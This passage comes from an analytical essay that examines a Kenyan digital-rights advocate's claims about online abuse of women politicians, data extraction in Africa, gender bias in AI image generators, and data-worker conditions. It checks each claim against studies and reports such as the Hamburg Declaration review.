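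She also argued that the same content affects women and men differently. A meme can make a male leader seem charismatic but harm a woman leader. She said platforms treat people with verified accounts as important and exclude them from some protections. TechCabal writes that she has investigated this but gives no data. She blamed part of the problem on technology companies' cuts to diversity programmes, which she said had removed many of the Black women who used to argue for users like her.

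Her complaint that the internet was built in English has better support. The software used in the Ugandan study classed abuse in local languages as neutral, and the researchers urged platforms to spend more on moderation in those languages.

Mwendwa also argued that attackers face almost no consequences. She cited Marielle Franco, a Brazilian councilwoman who endured coordinated online attacks before gunmen killed her in 2018. Mwendwa said that most people who take part in such large campaigns are never caught and go on to attack other women. Franco's case doesn't show that online abuse led to her murder. The Kenyan interviews are better evidence that attackers go unpunished, because so few of the women learned who their attackers were.

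#### Meta in Nigeria

The last step is jurisdiction, and it is difficult to sue a company that has no local office. TechCabal illustrates this with Nigeria, whose authorities took Meta, Facebook's owner, to court over data privacy in 2024. By its account, the case took two years and left Meta with a $220 million fine for unfair and discriminatory practices. Meta had not fully paid the fine by April 2026. It also settled a separate $32.8 million penalty over users' data.

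The case supports only part of her argument. Nigeria won, so African authorities can hold a large platform to account, at least in a market that size. The delay in payment supports her argument. But the dispute was about how Meta handled data and competed, and a government has resources that a candidate targeted with a doctored photograph does not. Courts also have jurisdiction over people who post abuse from inside the country, and the obstacles in those cases are anonymity and the police.

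#### The elections of 2024 and 2025

According to TechCabal, Mwendwa believes weak accountability is why "women's numbers dropped" in the more than 70 elections held across 60 countries in 2024 and 2025. The wording is the journalist's paraphrase, so she may have put it more carefully.

The article cites a UN Women figure showing that women's share of cabinet posts fell from 23.3 percent in 2024 to 22.9 percent in 2025. This is not enough to support its claim. The fall is less than half a percentage point, and presidents and prime ministers usually choose cabinets, so it doesn't measure how women did with voters. The figure is also a worldwide average, which doesn't compare countries where women faced more abuse with those where they faced less. Online abuse was already common well before 2024. In Kenya, *Byte Bullies* records that more women ran and more won in 2022 than before, despite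 the abuse it documents. Women might have gained more without the abuse, but weak party support and a lack of money also held them back.

The surveys that TechCabal cites do not quite show whether abuse makes women leave politics or keeps them from entering it. In one by the charity Plan International, which covered girls and young women rather than politicians, 58 percent had experienced online harassment, and a quarter of those had left a platform or said less in public.

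UN Women's *Online harassment risks pushing Kenyan women out of politics* (2023) reports, from a 2022 analysis, that some women leaders had ended their political careers after abuse and others had left the platforms. One candidate, Tullie Apiyo, faced severe harassment on Facebook when she ran in 2022, and afterwards took an appointed post as a gender affairs officer in Kisumu. These accounts make it plausible that abuse drives some women out of politics, but they don't show how many. Pollicy's interviews can't show this either, because all 29 women interviewed held office. To find out, researchers would have to follow women from before they decide whether to run, including those who decide against it.

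## What does she argue about data and AI in Africa?

Mwendwa argues that companies collect data in Africa but most of the benefit goes elsewhere. She says AI models misrepresent Africans, and African women in particular, because of the data used to build them, and that these errors then reach public life, including elections. She wants the people whom the data describes to have a share in decisions about it. She made all these points in her undated interview with the International Forum for Democratic Studies, which is probably from the second half of 2024 because she refers to "the recent protests in Kenya".

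She talks about AI risks that people already face. She told Kaplan in 2025 that facial recognition works less well on darker skin. She also said that false stories spread quickly because there is little fact-checking in local languages such as Kiswahili or Sheng, a Nairobi slang that mixes Kiswahili with English. In the Forum interview, she said that people had used AI-generated media for abuse around elections and during the protests. She has said nothing in her published interviews about humans losing control of advanced AI.

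### Who gains from African data

On the 2023 Development Gateway podcast, Mwendwa called the existing rules for data short-sighted and exploitative. In the later Forum interview, she used the term "data extractivism", a critical name for taking data from a community while the benefits go elsewhere. She said that widely used apps collect data in Africa, that companies exchange it in partnership deals, and that the benefits to African societies are "difficult to identify". In April 2026 she told TechCabal that young Africans still "give our data that goes to build new platforms for other continents".

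She named no company, deal or data set in any of these interviews. *Unlocking the power in gender data* (Bobina, 2024), a Pollicy report that Mwendwa reviewed but did not write, gives a more concrete example. A Kenyan interviewee who takes part in treaty negotiations described a dispute over open data. Governments publish it, others build products from it, and the governments then have to buy those products.

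Mining is an imperfect comparison because a company can copy a data set without depriving anyone of it. The community instead loses control and a share of the profit. Keeping data at home would not restore the profit, and it has a drawback. Bobina found that African governments' suspicion of the West had stalled progress towards open data, which also hurts local groups that need official figures.

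Mwendwa's first two steps are also in some tension. If companies already hold so much African data, it is odd that their models reflect so little knowledge of Africa. She answers that technology companies lack people in positions of power who would use the data well. This explains only part of the problem, because the data companies collect can differ from the data their models need. An app may record payments and locations, whereas an image generator is trained on captioned pictures.

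### What image generators show

Mwendwa gave the Forum several examples of bias in image generators. She said that if someone asks for a future African country with good roads, the picture may have tarmac but no streetlights or footpath, while the same request for an American city produces something close to a utopia. In pictures of African villages, some models show women doing menial jobs and men doing higher-status work.

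She then applied this to elections. People now make campaign posters with these tools, and she said some posters showed women only as voters in a crowd, never as candidates or election officials.

She was reporting an observation rather than a measurement, and she didn't name the tools or prompts or say how many posters she had seen. It would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could ask several models for a few hundred Kenyan election posters each, without mentioning gender, and count how often the candidate is a woman. The researcher should then compare that share with the real share of women among candidates, because a model that accurately reflected Kenyan politics would still show mostly men.

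Recent studies of other subjects make her observation plausible. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday situations and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five leading models. In the roughly 2.3 million images they kept, women appeared mostly in caring roles and men in technical or physical work. Women were also underrepresented in scenes involving money.

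*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations. On average, the models showed women 20 to 46 percentage points less often than American employment figures would suggest. Women make up 48 percent of scientists in those figures, but 82 to 99 percent of the scientists in the images were men.

The result for cleaners counts against part of Mwendwa's account. Women hold 46 percent of cleaning jobs in the American figures, yet 80 to 92 percent of the cleaners in the images were men. The models underrepresented women in a low-status job as well as a high-status one. The results may differ when a prompt names an African village, but that would need a separate test.

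The bias also varies between models. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that two Stable Diffusion models favoured men and that Meta's Emu was more balanced. OpenAI's DALL-E showed more women than men in most of their tests. They noticed that OpenAI was changing users' prompts behind the scenes, which may explain the result. If so, a company can change who appears in its pictures without new training data, and Mwendwa's explanation that AI systems reflect their training data is incomplete.

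*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six image models on jobs that included hospital roles. Every nurse was a woman and most surgeons were men, though one model, FLUX.1-dev, produced women in most roles. Prompt wording also affected gender, as adding "corporate" produced more men and adding "beautiful" produced more women.

*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to her point about roles. In its examples, the model depicts a person of the gender the user specifies, but it shows the man doing the job and the woman posing for the camera. An earlier method for correcting bias still left the woman posing or idle in every pair of images the paper displays. Counting women would miss this, since a poster could include a woman candidate but show her smiling beside a man giving the speech.

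In 2026 Mwendwa told TechCabal that developers build technology to "a white male standard". The studies support the "male" part of this claim for many models, though not for DALL-E or FLUX.1-dev. Their main results concern gender rather than race, and none of them is about African women or election posters.

She also argued that such pictures influence voters, since first-time voters are less likely to take a woman candidate seriously if they have rarely seen women shown as candidates. This could happen, but a woman who runs for office will put her own face on her posters, so the effect should come mainly from generic images, such as posters urging people to vote. Designers can easily fix these by asking for a woman candidate and checking what she is doing in the picture.

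Deliberate abuse is harder to stop. Mwendwa said that when regulators restrict AI in elections, people hire providers in other countries to make fake images, which candidates then use to intimidate and demoralise opponents.

### Individual and community rights

Data protection laws mostly give rights to individuals. On the podcast, Beverley Hatcher-Mbu asked what marginalised groups lose under such a system, and what individuals would lose under one built around communities.

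Mwendwa had already defined digital rights as ordinary human rights exercised in digital spaces, including through fitness trackers, smart fridges and surveillance cameras. She didn't answer the second half of the question, but replied that current systems make Africans dependent on technology that doesn't meet their needs. She wanted companies and governments to work out the rules with the communities they had left out.

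That half matters because the people who speak for a community may not speak for the women in it. A woman who wants to keep her health records private needs a right she can use against both her neighbours and a company. There is still a good case for some community rights. Bobina points out that the law concentrates on data that identifies a person and neglects anonymised and aggregated data. A lender could use anonymous figures to refuse loans to a whole district, and no individual could complain that anyone had misused her personal data. It is sensible to add community rights while keeping individual ones.

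Mwendwa also thought that Africa had too little say in the rules. In November 2022 she visited technology companies in Silicon Valley, the White House and the State Department with a group of women human rights defenders. The people she met discussed the European and Asian markets, and Africa came up only "here and there". She added that Kenyan AI developers had no framework of their own and relied on standards from the global north.

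Bobina heard a similar complaint about data protection laws modelled on the European Union's. One Kenyan interviewee said that countries short of time or money, or eager for investment, tend to adopt foreign rules as they are. But borrowed rules can still protect people if someone enforces them. An interviewee said that those dealing with a data breach at a Zambian mobile money company felt they were "making up things as we go". Zambia had a law by then but lacked procedures for applying it.

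#### The six pillars

Bobina's report draws on 12 interviews and four focus groups in Ghana, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia. Most participants knew little about gender data or data governance, a limitation that Bobina acknowledges. The report is therefore more useful for its principles than as evidence of what people in the four countries want.

It proposes six pillars of Afro-feminist data governance: data justice, data literacy, women's embodied knowledge, decoloniality, legal plurality and feminist movement building. Data justice means taking account of past harm as well as treating people equally now. Data literacy is included because citizens and officials who don't understand data cannot shape the rules for it. Embodied knowledge means treating a woman's experience of her own life as evidence. Decoloniality gives priority to local and indigenous knowledge over Western methods. Under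 legal plurality, people harmed by data systems could seek redress through "community justice" outside the state. Movement building means investing in feminist groups and listening to them.

Legal plurality is the pillar most likely to backfire. According to Bobina, community justice would be cheaper, faster and more familiar than the courts, which many women struggle to reach. But Bobina defines patriarchy as male authority that works partly through cultural and religious institutions, and in many places those same institutions settle local disputes. Women would need a guaranteed right to go to court instead, which Bobina doesn't discuss.

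### Her remedies

Mwendwa's own proposals are more practical. She told Kaplan that developers should involve communities in creating and vetting data sets instead of scraping content without consent. In the Forum interview, she urged platforms to hire more Africans, who could supply more accurate data about places they know and bring the technology home to build their own tools. She said hiring should reflect the continent's more than 1,000 languages. No company will employ speakers of all of them for every product, so it would be more realistic for companies to share a pool of paid reviewers.

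She also wants civil society groups to raise awareness of these issues in local languages and to help oversee AI systems. Pollicy was such a group, so she was partly arguing for a larger role for her own organisation. That doesn't make her wrong, but someone has to decide which groups take part. She rejected "box-ticking exercises" that include women without listening to them.

At a webinar with Ololade Faniyi in November 2025, Mwendwa argued that African women are not only victims of technology. According to the University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), she used examples from feminist organising and online communities to show women's creativity and care. Both speakers saw sovereignty as a question of who gets to imagine technology as well as who owns the data. They offered no blueprint and rejected the expectation that Africans must supply neat alternatives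 to systems they did not design. This is reasonable for a critic, but a ministry drafting an AI law still needs proposals like the ones she gave Kaplan.

Mwendwa has remained interested in the subject since she left Pollicy. In *AWDF welcomes new Director of Partnerships and Voice*, Nyamweda (2026) writes that Mwendwa is particularly interested in how African women can shape the technologies that determine their lives.

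### Better data or more data?

Mwendwa told Kaplan that an AI system trained on 1,000 diverse, well-documented examples "is better than 10,000 random ones". This is right for some purposes. If speakers of a small language write 0.5 percent of the posts in a scraped collection, a random 10,000 posts would include about 50 of theirs. A curated set of 1,000 that reserves a tenth for their posts would include 100, giving a model twice as much of their language to learn from. Scraping more posts from the same sources would leave their share at 0.5 percent.

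The result is the opposite for speakers of the dominant language, because the random set has roughly ten times as many of their posts. The claim also fails for the first stage of training a language model, which requires vast amounts of text. A small, careful data set is more useful for fine-tuning, which adjusts a model already trained on a much larger collection, and for testing whether the model works for the people it is meant to serve.

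Her other strong claim is that AI that understands Kiswahili slang or regional nuances "will always outperform generic global models". This is partly true by definition, since a system that understands slang will do better on slang than one that doesn't. But a model built for Swahili may not understand it better than a large general model, which is also trained on Swahili text. "Always" would also require the local model to do better at every task. It might be better at spotting insults in Sheng but worse at answering a medical question in standard Swahili, if the general model was trained on far more medical writing.

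English-only software failed in Pollicy's Ugandan election study, which supports the case for localisation. But without an accuracy figure for the team's own model, it is unclear how much localisation helped.

*One Year of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026), by UNDP and Germany's development ministry (BMZ), describes newer work by GSMA, the mobile operators' association. GSMA's African AI Languages initiative covers 61 languages and has launched a Swahili reasoning model. It has also developed reasoning benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in five languages. The report gives no scores, so the launch alone doesn't show that the Swahili model beats a general one. Testing her claim would require comparing the two kinds of model on the same questions, task by task.

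### The workers behind AI

Mwendwa also objects to how companies treat the people whose work AI depends on. She told Kaplan that gig workers in Nairobi earned too little for training global AI systems. TechCabal reports that her friends at the Data Labelers Association have documented the treatment of Africans who moderate violent content for Meta and other platforms. Recruiters describe the job as a quick task and have workers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the workers then see child abuse and graphic attacks without any support. Bobina adds that "smart" technologies seem to need little human effort, which hides the many people in the global South who work in precarious conditions to keep them running.

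African courts have more power here than over most of what the platforms do, because the workers are in Kenya even though the company may have no office there. A Kenyan interviewee told Bobina that the High Court had twice recognised content moderators as employees of Meta. The interviewee expected that such companies would gradually have to accept Kenyan law.

Mwendwa said that in markets where the law is "still playing catch-up", companies "will always find labour". If Kenya alone demanded higher pay and counselling, an outsourcing firm could move the jobs to a country with weaker rules. International standards would make that harder, which is a good reason to support a binding convention, as the *Fair Digital Kazi* manifesto does. Mwendwa expects young Africans to lead the work on labour standards, "however painful it is".

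### What followed the Hamburg Declaration

Mwendwa judged the Hamburg Declaration by whether it changed anything in practice. She told Kaplan that she wanted a central role for the Global South in rulemaking, accountability for past data exploitation, and measurement of how AI affects different groups, not just how well the technology performs.

UNDP and BMZ's *Hamburg Declaration on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly meets her demand about rulemaking. Its endorsers, including Pollicy, agreed to strive to include marginalised groups in designing and governing AI. The text also covers biased algorithms, local languages and audits with input from local communities. But it is not legally binding and does not address past data exploitation.

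Fifteen organisations made more specific promises in UNDP and BMZ's *List of Individual Commitments* (2025). Data Science Nigeria promised to train its models on data that reflects African societies, and Mobile Web Ghana promised that 60 percent of the people in its AI programmes would be women and girls. Pollicy isn't on the list. None of the fifteen promised anything about the pay or conditions of data workers.

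By June 2026 there were 58 endorsers, 13 of which contributed results to the one-year review by UNDP and Germany's development ministry (BMZ). FAIR Forward, a German development programme, had trained more than 256,000 people in Africa and Asia and supported 91 open data sets. BMZ had promised 160,000 trainees by 2030 and 30 open data sets by 2026. Either the targets were modest or the totals include work from before the declaration.

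The GSMA language models are closer to the change Mwendwa wanted, as is a scheme from Fairwork, a research project on working conditions, to audit and certify the companies in AI supply chains. Most of the other figures are counts of people trained or data sets released, which don't show whether AI systems now work better for African women. The review includes no example of a company answering for past data exploitation, probably the most expensive of her demands.
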